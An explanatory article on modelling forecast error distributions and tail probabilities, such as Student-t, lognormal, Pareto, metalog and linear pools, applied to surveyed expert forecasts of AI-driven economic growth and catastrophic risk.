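# Error distributions and tail modelling in forecasts of AI's economic and catastrophic impacts

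## Forecast distributions and their tails

Forecasts of AI's effects on growth, jobs or human safety often appear as single numbers. A fuller forecast, which statisticians call a density forecast, gives a probability distribution over all the values the outcome might take. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) traces the idea back more than 50 years and describes its use in meteorology, economics and energy forecasting. The shape of the distribution makes little difference to the probability of ordinary outcomes, but it can change the probability of extreme ones by a factor of thousands. Much of the argument about AI concerns extreme outcomes.

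Published views on how AI will affect growth vary widely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists estimates of how much AI might add to yearly growth, including 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario based on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a figure between these when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent" (quoted in Tangermann, *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*).

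### The chance of growth above 10%

Suppose two forecasters are estimating the probability that AI lifts yearly economic growth in the United States above 10%. Both give a median of 4%, a 10th percentile of 1% and a 90th percentile of 7%, so each sees a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1% and the same chance of growth above 7%. These figures are the median answers that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate prediction, gave for 2045–2049 under rapid AI progress in a survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

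The first forecaster draws a normal distribution, or bell curve, through the three points. The second draws a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also symmetric and bell-shaped but has thicker tails. Both curves fit the shared percentiles equally well, but they give different probabilities of high growth. The probability of growth above 10% is 0.5% under the normal distribution and 2.3% under the Student-t. For growth above 15%, it is about 1 in 760,000 under the normal and about 1 in 220 under the Student-t.

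The figures just compared are exceedance probabilities, or the probabilities that an outcome is larger than a stated level. Such levels lie in the tail of a distribution, the part far from its centre. To estimate how far the outcome may be from a central forecast, a forecaster needs an error distribution, which is the distribution assumed for the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the central forecast is for growth of 4%, growth above 10% is an error of more than 6 percentage points, and the error distribution gives the probability of an error that large.

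### The main shapes

The normal distribution has the density

f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The distance from the centre enters as a square inside an exponential, so each further step outwards cuts the exceedance probability by a larger factor than the step before. Normal errors arise when many small and independent influences add up.

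When influences multiply, the result tends towards the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normal:

f(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (xσ√(2π)), for x above 0.

In a lognormal distribution, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the variable's logarithm. The distribution has a long right tail, which can pull the mean far above the typical outcome. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) plots a high-variance case in which 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and the median is 13% of the mean. Even so, a lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law.

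The Student-t distribution has a density proportional to

(1 + (x − μ)² / νs²)^(−(ν + 1)/2),

where s sets the scale and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. Far from the centre its exceedance probability falls as the power ν of the distance: with ν = 3, doubling the distance divides the probability by about eight. As ν grows the curve approaches the normal. It arises when errors are normal but the forecaster has to estimate their spread from limited data, as a derivation below shows.

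For quantities with a floor and no obvious ceiling, such as the losses from a disaster, the standard fat-tailed model is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x at or above the minimum m.

Heavy tails can arise when exponential growth stops after a random, exponentially distributed time. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes an AI-specific mechanism in which a control parameter fluctuates randomly near a critical threshold and a small further push produces a sudden jump in the system's behaviour. The paper gives a mathematical argument for when such tails would appear, but no record of AI damage from which to measure them.

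A forecaster can also avoid choosing a formula. A non-parametric density takes its shape from the data, and the simplest kind is a histogram. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) uses the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which around 60 respondents a quarter assign probabilities to fixed intervals of inflation, growth and unemployment. A smoother version places a small bell curve over each data point and averages the curves. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) turns a set of simulated outcomes into a density forecast with bell curves of this kind. For N points X₁ to X_N the basic formula is

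f(x) = (1/Nh) Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h),

where K is the standard normal density and the bandwidth h sets the width of each bump. This construction suits cases with plenty of points and no good reason to prefer a formula.

A kernel density estimate is weakest in the tail, where there are few points or none. If 35 point forecasts of growth are all at or below 7% and the bandwidth is one percentage point, the estimated probability of growth above 10% is at most 0.14%. Replacing one of the 35 with a forecast of 32% raises that probability by about 1/35, or 2.9 percentage points. One superforecaster in the survey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, did predict growth of 32% a year for 2030 to 2050. With so few points, the estimated tail depends mostly on who was on the panel.

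The next table compares the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation). Each entry is the probability of an outcome more than the stated distance above the mean.

| Distance above the mean | Normal | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Student-t divided by normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 9.1% | 0.6 |
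| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.9 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.7% | 5 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00003% | 0.16% | about 5,600 |

Up to two standard deviations, the fat-tailed curve gives smaller probabilities than the normal because it has less probability in the shoulders of the bell and more in the centre and far tail. A forecaster who checks a model only against everyday errors may therefore see nothing wrong with the normal. The tail probability also depends on the method of matching the two curves. In the growth example, the curves shared their 10th and 90th percentiles, and the Student-t gave a 2.3% probability of growth above 10%. If they had shared a variance instead, it would have given 1.1%.

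### The tail index

The power at which exceedance probability falls with size is the tail index, alpha (α). For the Pareto it is the α in the formula, and for the Student-t it equals the degrees of freedom. Taleb and colleagues use the general definition, which calls a distribution fat-tailed if

P(X ≥ x) = L(x) · x^(−α),

where L(x) varies so slowly that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 for any fixed t as x grows. The normal and the lognormal both fail this test because their tails fall faster than any power. The smaller alpha is, the fatter the tail. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, name earthquakes, floods, financial markets, insurance, pandemics and wars as places where such tails occur.

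A Pareto distribution has an infinite mean when its alpha is 1 or less. If deaths follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 million, the range can be split into doublings (1 to 2 million, 2 to 4 million, and so on), each of which adds its probability times the average size within it to the mean. When alpha is 2, each contribution is half the one before, so the sum is finite. When alpha is 1, each doubling has half the probability of the one before but twice the average size, so every contribution is about 0.69 million and the sum is infinite. Below 1, the contributions increase. The variance depends on squared sizes and is infinite when alpha is 2 or less. More generally, the average of the pth power of the outcome is finite only if alpha is larger than p.

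Any sample has an average, but when alpha is at or below 1 there is no finite mean for it to converge to, and it jumps upwards whenever a new record arrives. When alpha is slightly above 1, the mean exists but is of little practical use. Taleb and colleagues estimate that at an alpha of about 1.13, a sample average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution.

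Exceedance probabilities remain well defined for any alpha, since they always lie between 0 and 1. Taleb and colleagues accept that a forecaster can often estimate them, but consider them nearly useless for managing risk because they leave out how far the outcome goes beyond the threshold. The growth example partly supports this view. If growth exceeds 10%, its expected value is 10.7% under the first forecaster's normal curve and 13.5% under the second's Student-t. Someone setting a budget needs this expected value as well as the exceedance probability, but the probability is enough for a decision that depends only on whether the outcome crosses a threshold.

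### Variation in the world and doubt about the model

A forecast distribution can be wide for two reasons. Outcomes may vary even when the forecaster knows the process perfectly, as when rolling a fair die, which statisticians often call aleatory uncertainty. The forecaster may also be unsure what the process is, which is often called epistemic uncertainty. A density forecast should include both, and adding epistemic uncertainty usually fattens the tail.

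Suppose errors in a growth forecast are normal with mean zero, and the forecaster thinks a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and one of 3 points are equally likely. An error above 6 points is practically impossible if the standard deviation is 1 point and has a probability of 2.3% if it is 3 points, so the forecast probability is about 1.1%. A single normal distribution with the same overall variance would give 0.4%. Almost all the probability of a very large error comes from the possibility that the world is more volatile than the forecaster's best guess.

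The general method, as Petropoulos and colleagues set it out, is to write down the forecast for each possible value of the unknown quantities and then average over those values, weighting each by its probability given the data. For an error e with unknown variance σ² this is

p(e) = ∫ p(e | σ²) p(σ²) dσ².

Let the error be normal for any given variance, and let the variance follow an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance, with shape ν/2 and scale νs²/2. The product inside the integral is then proportional to

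(σ²)^(−(ν + 1)/2 − 1) · exp(−(νs² + e²) / 2σ²).

Integrating over σ² leaves (νs² + e²)^(−(ν + 1)/2), and dividing by a constant gives (1 + e²/(νs²))^(−(ν + 1)/2), which is the form of the Student-t density. Each error is normal given its variance, so the power-law tail comes entirely from uncertainty about the variance.

The degrees of freedom then measure how much the forecaster has learned. With a standard uninformative prior, estimating both the mean and the variance from four past errors leaves 3 degrees of freedom, the fat-tailed case in the table. With a hundred past errors, the curve is close to normal. A fat tail in a forecast is therefore weak evidence of a fat tail in the world, because more data would thin the forecast's tail without changing the world's. The result also depends on the inverse-gamma assumption, which allows arbitrarily large variances. If the forecaster could rule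 out standard deviations above some ceiling, the far tail would again fall at the normal's rate. The averaging also covers only the models the forecaster wrote down. Petropoulos and colleagues stress that the standard method assumes the true process is among them, which is a strong assumption for an economy changed by AI.

### Growth rates and levels

The quantity being forecast matters as much as the curve. Let output today be Y₀ and let it grow at a constant, continuously compounded rate g for T years, so that

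Y_T = Y₀ · e^(gT).

If output starts at Y₀ and grows at a constant rate g, its logarithm after time T is ln Y₀ + gT. If the forecaster's error about g is normal with standard deviation s, the error in the logarithm is normal with standard deviation sT. Output itself is then lognormal, so its distribution has a long right tail even though the distribution of the growth rate has thin tails.

If the first forecaster's range of 1% to 7% around 4% applies to a growth rate held for 25 years, the median economy ends at 2.7 times its present size, the 10th percentile at 1.3 times and the 90th at 5.8 times. The symmetric range for growth becomes a lopsided one for output, with a mean of 3.2 times, well above the median. The width of this range depends on assuming that one uncertain rate persists throughout. If each year's error were independent of the last, the standard deviation of the logarithm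 of output would grow with the square root of T, and after 25 years it would be a fifth as large as with a persistent rate. Even modest differences in growth add up when they persist. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, growth that reaches 3.5% a year under rapid progress yields an economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5%.

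Errors in the growth rate have more drastic effects when their tails are fatter. Taleb and colleagues point out that if the rate follows an exponential distribution, the level follows a power law. With an average rate r, the level after T years has a tail index of 1/(rT). If AI's uncertain contribution to growth averages 1% a year, the index is 4 after 25 years and 1 after a century, when the mean is no longer finite. With a Student-t for the growth rate, expected output is infinite at any horizon, because output rises exponentially with the growth rate while the tail of the rate's distribution declines only as a power law. A forecaster who adopts the Student-t as a cautious choice for growth therefore cannot report a meaningful average for output in 2050, but can still report the median and other percentiles.

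### Bounded and unbounded outcomes

An employment rate must lie between 0 and 100%, as must the share of the population that a catastrophe kills. Output cannot fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit. Karger and colleagues follow this division by using normal distributions for GDP growth, gamma distributions (which start at zero and have a right tail) for household income, and beta distributions for shares such as labour force participation. The beta density is proportional to x^(a − 1) · (1 − x)^(b − 1) for x between 0 and 1. Depending on a and b, it can concentrate probability in the middle or near either limit. A distribution that ignores a limit can give substantial probability to impossible values. For example, a normal distribution for the share of people killed, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, puts 31% of its probability below zero.

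A bounded outcome has a finite mean and variance, so strictly it cannot be fat-tailed, but it can behave as if it were over most of its range. For example, the Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 million deaths and an alpha of 0.5 has a median of 4 million deaths. If every outcome above 8 billion, roughly the world's population, is counted as 8 billion, the mean becomes finite, at about 178 million. Half of that mean comes from the 1.1% of cases in which everyone dies. If the cap is 4 billion instead, the mean falls to about 125 million, although the data on ordinary events would look the same.

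Whether a disaster appears in a forecast can also depend on the choice between a bounded and an unbounded measure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. Growth up to that moment would fall near the centre of a distribution of yearly growth, but the share of the population killed would then go from zero to its upper limit of 100%.

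## Fitting a distribution to a forecaster's percentiles

Surveys usually ask a forecaster for the 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles rather than a whole distribution. The 10th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. An analyst then chooses a type of curve and adjusts it until it passes through the answers, or close to them.

Suppose an economist gives 1%, 3.5% and 7% as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for yearly growth. These answers put 10% of the probability above 7% but leave open how it is spread. The economist might think growth could reach 8% at most, or that it has a one-in-ten chance of reaching 30%. On these answers alone, the chance of growth above 10% could be anything from zero to 10%, and so could the chance of growth above 30%. Any more exact figure comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

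### The survey's design and answers

Karger and colleagues collected one detailed set of such percentiles for AI's economic effects in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They invited 4,866 economists, AI company staff and AI policy researchers, of whom 147 finished and 121 (69 economists and 52 AI experts) met the entry criteria. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the American public also took part. The survey took eight hours on average. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

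Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days.

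The scenarios describe capabilities, and respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly businesses would adopt them. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average.

Every respondent gave a median for each scenario. The survey collected 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid-progress scenario and for an unconditional forecast, which covers all scenarios together. The table shows the answers for growth in 2045–2049 and for labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, at the start of 2050. Participation stood at 62.6% in January 2025.

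| Group and forecast | Growth: 10th, 50th, 90th percentile | Participation: 10th, 50th, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, unconditional | 0.4%, 2.5%, 5.0% | 50.0%, 58.3%, 65.0% |
| Economists, rapid progress | 1.0%, 3.5%, 7.0% | 45.5%, 55.0%, 61.0% |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 2.3%, 5.3%, 9.3% | 45.7%, 54.0%, 61.3% |
| Superforecasters, rapid progress | 1.0%, 4.0%, 7.0% | 46.8%, 54.6%, 63.0% |
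| General public, rapid progress | 2.5%, 4.5%, 7.1% | 53.3%, 58.0%, 62.5% |

Each number is the group's median answer for that percentile, calculated separately, so a row may not match any one person's forecast. Individual answers varied widely, especially for the upper percentiles. Under rapid progress, a quarter of economists put their 90th percentile for growth at 5% or lower, and a quarter put it at 10% or higher. A quarter of AI experts put theirs at 15.9% or higher. The group medians were more stable. When another panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median 90th percentile among its economists was 7.1%, almost the same as the 7.0% in the table.

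### The curves fitted in the survey

Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each respondent's answers and chose its type by the outcome's possible range, so they used a normal distribution for growth and a beta distribution for participation. They treated growth as unbounded, although they note that it cannot fall below −100%. Choosing by range is a sensible way to avoid impossible values, but it gives no reason to prefer a normal distribution to a Student-t, since both are unbounded.

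A curve with two adjustable parameters also cannot pass through three arbitrary percentiles. The economists' answers for participation under rapid progress are lopsided, with the 10th percentile 9.5 points below the median and the 90th only 6 points above it. A beta distribution that matches the outer two answers (a ≈ 36, b ≈ 32) has a median of 53.3% instead of 55%. It gives a 1.4% chance that participation falls below 40%, compared with 2.6% for the two-piece normal described below, a skewed curve that matches all three answers.

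The survey's fitted curves also had to be consistent with each respondent's scenario probabilities. Suppose a respondent's unconditional forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point, her rapid-progress forecast has one of 3 points, and she gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The rapid scenario alone then contributes 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 to an overall variance of 1, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance. Karger and colleagues removed such cases from their analysis of variance. These cases made up 7% of economists' growth forecasts for 2030, 16% of those for 2050, and about 40% of the general public's. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a case may fail because the respondent's beliefs conflict or because the curve fits badly. Passing the test is weak evidence that the tail is right, because the test uses only means and variances, and a normal and a Student-t can share both.

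### One set of answers, seven curves

The economists' 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth under rapid progress are 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. The probability of much higher growth depends heavily on the curve fitted to them. The simplest method ignores the median and matches the outer two. In a normal distribution, these lie 1.282 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the mean is 4% and the standard deviation is 3/1.282, or 2.34 percentage points. The chance of growth above 10% is then 0.5%, compared with 2.3% under a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Both results are the same as for the superforecasters, who gave the same outer percentiles. Under the normal distribution, growth of 30% is 11 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about 6 in 10²⁹.

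In the Student-t distribution, the same percentiles lie 1.638 scale units from the centre, so the scale is 3/1.638, or 1.83 percentage points. Under this distribution, the chance of growth above 30% is 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,600.

Both curves are symmetric around 4%, but the economists' median was 3.5%. The normal gives a 42% chance of growth below 3.5% and the Student-t gives 40%, while the economists gave 50%. Their answers are skewed towards high growth, with the 90th percentile further from the median than the 10th.

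The two-piece normal allows for this by joining halves of two normal curves at the peak:

f(x) = √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂) · exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²), with σ = σ₁ below m and σ = σ₂ above it.

A two-piece normal distribution has three parameters, so it can match three percentiles as long as they are not too lopsided. Here the peak m is at 2.35%, with a spread σ₁ of 1.39 percentage points below it and σ₂ of 3.18 points above. The chance of growth above 10% is 1.1%, twice that under the normal distribution.

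A shifted lognormal, which is a lognormal moved along the axis by a fixed amount, can be fitted by hand. The gap above the median is 3.5 points and the gap below it is 2.5 points, a ratio of 1.4, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(1.4)/1.282, or 0.263. Matching the percentiles then puts the distribution's starting point at −5.25% and its median 8.75 points above that. Under this fit, the chance of growth above 10% is 1.7%.

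The metalog, which Keelin introduced in 2016, is more flexible. It has a formula for the outcome at each cumulative probability y, in place of a formula for the density. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, use a version with three terms:

M(y) = a₁ + a₂ ln(y/(1 − y)) + a₃ (y − 0.5) ln(y/(1 − y)).

At y = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so a₁ is the median, 3.5. The distance between the outer percentiles gives a₂ = 6/(2 ln 9) = 1.365. Their skew around the median, 7 + 1 − 2 × 3.5 = 1, gives a₃ = 1/(0.8 ln 9) = 0.569. Solving M(y) = 10 gives a 1.9% chance of growth above 10%. Far up the tail, the probability of exceeding a given growth rate falls about tenfold for each additional 3.8 percentage points. The metalog's tail is therefore fatter than the normal's but eventually much thinner than the Student-t's.

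The piecewise uniform distribution spreads probability evenly between each pair of neighbouring percentiles. The percentiles determine the middle 80% of the distribution, but the analyst has to choose where the tails end. According to Rongen and colleagues, analysts usually take the lowest and highest values among the whole panel's estimates and the true answer, where it is known, then extend that range by 10% of its width at each end. If the panel's estimates ran from −5% to 20%, the limits would be −7.5% and 22.5%. The economists' top 10% would then be spread evenly from 7% to 22.5%, and the chance of growth above 10% would be 8.1%, whereas an upper limit of 10% would make that chance zero.

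The table shows these results and those for a two-piece Student-t, which is built like the two-piece normal but from halves of Student-t curves with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Curve | Growth above 10% | Growth above 30% | 99th percentile of growth | Growth below −5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, outer two matched | 0.5% | effectively zero | 9.4% | 1 in 17,000 |
| Student-t, outer two matched | 2.3% | 1 in 2,600 | 12.3% | 0.8% |
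| Two-piece normal | 1.1% | effectively zero | 10.1% | 1 in 30 million |
| Shifted lognormal | 1.7% | 1 in 18 million | 10.9% | effectively zero |
| Metalog | 1.9% | 1 in 9 million | 11.1% | 0.04% |
| Two-piece Student-t | 3.0% | 1 in 1,400 | 13.7% | 0.4% |
| Piecewise uniform, limits −7.5% and 22.5% | 8.1% | zero | 21% | 2.9% |

The last five curves all fit the economists' three answers exactly, but their probabilities of growth above 10% range from 1.1% to 8.1%. For growth above 30%, only the two Student-t curves give a probability large enough to matter in most decisions. Skewness changes the probability modestly at 10% and very little at 30%, where the probability depends almost entirely on how fast the tail falls.

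### Reasons for choosing each curve

The normal distribution's mean and variance can be calculated directly from the percentiles, which is convenient for an analysis of variance like the survey's. It suits questions about ordinary growth, but the forecaster's answers don't support its figures for extreme growth. The Student-t is better justified when the forecaster is unsure how variable the outcome is, because averaging over an unknown variance produces this curve. The analyst still has to choose the degrees of freedom, which can't be determined from three percentiles.

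Skewed curves match the stated median, but they implicitly assume a shape for the opposite tail. The two-piece normal gives only a 1 in 30 million chance that growth averages below −5% over the five years, and the shifted lognormal rules out anything below −5.25%. The economists expressed neither view. Karger and colleagues report that some economists, in their written reasons, mentioned existential risk from AI, social collapse and war as possible drags on output. Others doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because they saw no precedent for it. Given these comments, an analyst might want a fatter lower tail than the three percentiles imply, and perhaps a thinner upper one.

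The metalog is appealing because it is smooth, can take many shapes and usually needs no assumed limits. Rongen and colleagues tested whether it resembles what experts have in mind. They took studies in which experts had given five percentiles (the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th), removed the 25th and 75th, and tried to recover them from the other three. Neither the metalog nor the piecewise uniform recovered them well, though the piecewise uniform was somewhat closer on average. The metalog put too much probability near the centre. In about a fifth of cases, the expert had placed the removed percentile exactly halfway between its neighbours, which suggests that some experts fill in extra percentiles by simple interpolation.

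The authors infer that experts more often described flat, thin-tailed distributions than fat-tailed ones. However, their test concerned the middle of the distribution, so it is weak evidence of what the experts believed about outcomes beyond the 95th percentile. For many sets of five percentiles, the metalog produced a curve with negative probability in places, which the authors avoided by fitting each side of the median separately. Very lopsided sets of three percentiles needed an artificial limit. They recommend the piecewise uniform as the default for scoring and weighting experts. That is reasonable when the aim is to assume little between the stated percentiles, but it is a poor guide to extremes because its tail depends on the most extreme member of the panel, as the figures in the table show.

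### The accuracy of stated outer percentiles

Every curve so far was fitted as if the stated percentiles were accurate. Rongen and colleagues tested how accurate experts' percentiles are, using 6,864 estimates by 530 experts from 49 studies. The studies followed the Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions from their own field. In nearly all the studies, the outer percentiles were the 5th and 95th, so about one true answer in ten should have fallen outside them. More than that did, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

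The standard test in the Classical Model counts how many true answers fall into each interval. For an expert who states the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the observed shares over n questions are s, the test statistic is

2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

which for an accurate expert approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Only 27% of the experts had a p-value above 5%. For the other 73%, the usual statistical rule would reject the claim that their percentiles were accurate.

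Passing the test does not show that an expert's tails are right. Suppose that over 20 questions, three true answers fall below an expert's 5th percentile, three fall above the 95th, and seven fall in each of the two middle intervals. That is three times as many answers in the tails as the stated percentiles imply, but the expert still passes, with a statistic of 6.1 and a p-value of about 0.10. With four answers in each tail and six in each middle interval, the p-value falls to 0.006. The 49 studies averaged only about 12 questions each, and Rongen and colleagues caution that the chi-square approximation is not very accurate with so few.

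Tests that use the exact position of each true value in an expert's distribution need a curve for the tails, and their results depend on which curve is used. Under the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, 46% of the experts passed when their answers were fitted with piecewise uniform distributions, and 17% passed when the same answers were fitted with metalogs. A surprising outcome that often lies only a little beyond the 95th percentile in the wide tails of the piecewise uniform looks nearly impossible in the metalog's narrower tails.

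Overconfidence can change the forecast as much as the choice of curve does. If the economists' 10th and 90th percentiles for growth are really the 20th and 80th, the chance of growth above 10% rises from 0.5% to 4.6% under a normal distribution, and from 2.3% to 7.3% under a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. Correcting the percentiles therefore matters more at this level than switching curves. For growth above 30%, the Student-t's probability rises from 0.04% to 0.17%, but the normal's is still below one in a trillion, so widening a normal distribution is no substitute for using one with a fatter tail.

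Nobody yet knows how large the correction should be for AI forecasts. The test questions had answers that could be checked, but the growth forecasts are for the late 2040s in a scenario that may never occur. The median of a panel's percentiles may also behave differently from one expert's percentiles. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored on the historical data that the survey displayed prominently, which would keep their answers too close to past experience.

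### Better questions about the tail

One remedy is to ask for the 1st and 99th percentiles as well. If the 10th and 90th percentiles for growth are 1% and 7%, a symmetric curve is centred at 4%, and the 99th percentile determines the degrees of freedom of a Student-t. A 99th percentile of 9.4% implies a normal distribution, 12.3% implies 3 degrees of freedom and 15.1% implies 2. Rongen and colleagues also conclude that asking for more percentiles is the best way to learn an expert's full distribution.

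The answer to the extra question is also uncertain. An answer of 15.1% instead of 12.3% multiplies the chance of growth above 30% by five, and a forecaster may have no firm basis for choosing between the two. It is also hard to check whether anyone can state a 99th percentile accurately, because in a test with 12 questions, the true value would exceed an accurate expert's 99th percentile at least once only about one time in nine. Given how often experts misjudge the 5th and 95th percentiles, a stated 99th percentile is best treated as a rough minimum for the true one.

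Asking directly for the probability of a named extreme avoids some of the extrapolation. One could ask a forecaster, "What is the chance that growth averages more than 30% a year in 2045–2049?" Combined with the same outer percentiles, an answer of 0.04% again implies 3 degrees of freedom, 0.2% implies 2, and 1.2% implies 1, where the distribution has no finite mean. A named event also prompts the forecaster to think about how it could happen, such as through AI automating research itself, while a request for a 99th percentile may only prompt a larger number. However, small probabilities are hard to judge. Few people have experience that would help them tell a 1 in 500 chance from a 1 in 80 chance, and that difference can determine whether the fitted distribution has a finite mean.

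The analyst can also show forecasters what their answers imply. An economist who gave 1%, 3.5% and 7% could learn that a normal curve fitted to those figures gives a 1 in 190 chance of growth above 10% and almost no chance of growth above 30%, and could then keep or revise them. This feedback would fit into the survey by Karger and colleagues, where the team already contacted respondents whose forecasts were flagged as inconsistent and let them revise their answers. Those revisions changed the group results only slightly, but feedback on the tail could have a larger effect because the original questions didn't cover it. It could also steer the answers, much as the historical data on screen may have done. Showing each forecaster a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve through the same percentiles would reduce that risk, and the forecaster's choice between them would give the analyst information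 that the three percentiles don't contain.

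## Combining scenarios and forecasters into one distribution

A forecaster may have a different distribution for growth in each scenario of AI progress, and these distributions also differ between members of a panel. An analyst has to combine them to get a single probability of, say, growth above 10%. The choice of combination rule alone can change that probability tenfold.

### Mixtures of scenarios

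To merge scenarios, a forecaster weights each scenario's distribution by the scenario's probability. The result is a mixture, with the exceedance probability

P(Y > y) = Σ wₖ · Pₖ(Y > y),

where wₖ is the probability of scenario k and Pₖ(Y > y) is the exceedance probability within it.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists on average gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, which leaves 86% for slow or moderate progress. Suppose growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress is normal with a mean of 4.0% and a standard deviation of 2.34 percentage points, the curve fitted earlier to the economists' outer percentiles. Under slow or moderate progress, suppose it is normal with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a figure assumed for illustration. The chance of growth above 8% is then 4.4% under rapid progress and about 1 in 86,000 under slow or moderate progress. Weighted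 by the chance of each scenario, the overall chance is 0.6%, nearly all of it from the rapid scenario.

A single normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a much smaller probability. The mixture's mean μ is 2.71%, and its variance has two parts:

Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)² = 2.22 + 0.27 = 2.49.

The standard deviation is therefore 1.58 points, and a normal curve with these values puts the probability of growth above 8% at only 0.04%. The next table also includes a mixture in which the rapid scenario has a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same outer percentiles.

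| Growth above | One normal | Mixture of two normals | Mixture with Student-t for rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| 8% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1 in 520,000 | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 15% | effectively zero | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 1,500 |

At 5%, the three forecasts are almost the same. Between 8% and 10%, the mixture of normals has a much heavier tail than the single normal, although both of its parts are thin-tailed. Far enough out, the mixture falls as fast as its widest part, so it isn't fat-tailed in the strict sense. At 15%, the probability depends mostly on the curve chosen for the rapid scenario.

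The probability in the far tail is also nearly proportional to the weight on the rapid-progress scenario. The median economist in the survey gave that scenario 10%, while the median economist on the February 2026 panel gave it 20%. Raising the weight from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the chance of growth above 8%, from 0.4% to 0.9%.

A missing scenario can matter more than the weights or the curves. If the forecaster moved 1% of the probability to a scenario with growth around 30%, the chance of growth above 15% would rise from 1 in 5.5 million to about 1%.

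### Averaging probabilities or percentiles

There are two common ways to merge forecasters, which Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, compare. The linear pool averages the probabilities that the k forecasters give to each outcome:

F(x) = (1/k) Σ Fᵢ(x),

where Fᵢ(x) is forecaster i's probability of an outcome at or below x. Percentile averaging instead takes the outcome that each forecaster places at a given percentile α and averages those outcomes:

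F⁻¹(α) = (1/k) Σ Fᵢ⁻¹(α).

Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2% and another expects 6%, both with normal distributions and standard deviations of 1 point. Averaging their percentiles gives a normal distribution centred at 4% with the same standard deviation, so the chance of growth above 7% is about 0.1%. The linear pool averages their probabilities instead. The more optimistic forecaster gives growth above 7% a 16% chance and the other gives it almost none, so the pooled chance is about 8%.

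Both methods give the same mean, but the linear pool's variance is 5, while percentile averaging gives a variance of 1. The pool's extra variance comes from the distance between the two forecasters' means. Percentile averaging can produce a forecast that neither forecaster would accept. Here it gives a 68% chance that growth falls between 3% and 5%, a range to which each forecaster gave 16%.

The case for percentile averaging starts by assuming that forecasters are calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall below their stated 90th percentiles 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, show that a linear pool tends to be more spread out than the forecasts it combines. Pooling different calibrated forecasts therefore tends to produce one that is too wide.

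For example, let growth be 2% plus three independent influences, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the first influence and another knows the second, so each correctly states a variance of 2. The average of their central forecasts has an error variance of only 1.5 because it draws on what both of them know. Percentile averaging gives a variance of 2, which is somewhat too large, and the linear pool gives an even larger one, 2.5 on average. If the forecasters shared what they knew, they could reduce the variance to 1, but a survey analyst usually sees only their distributions.

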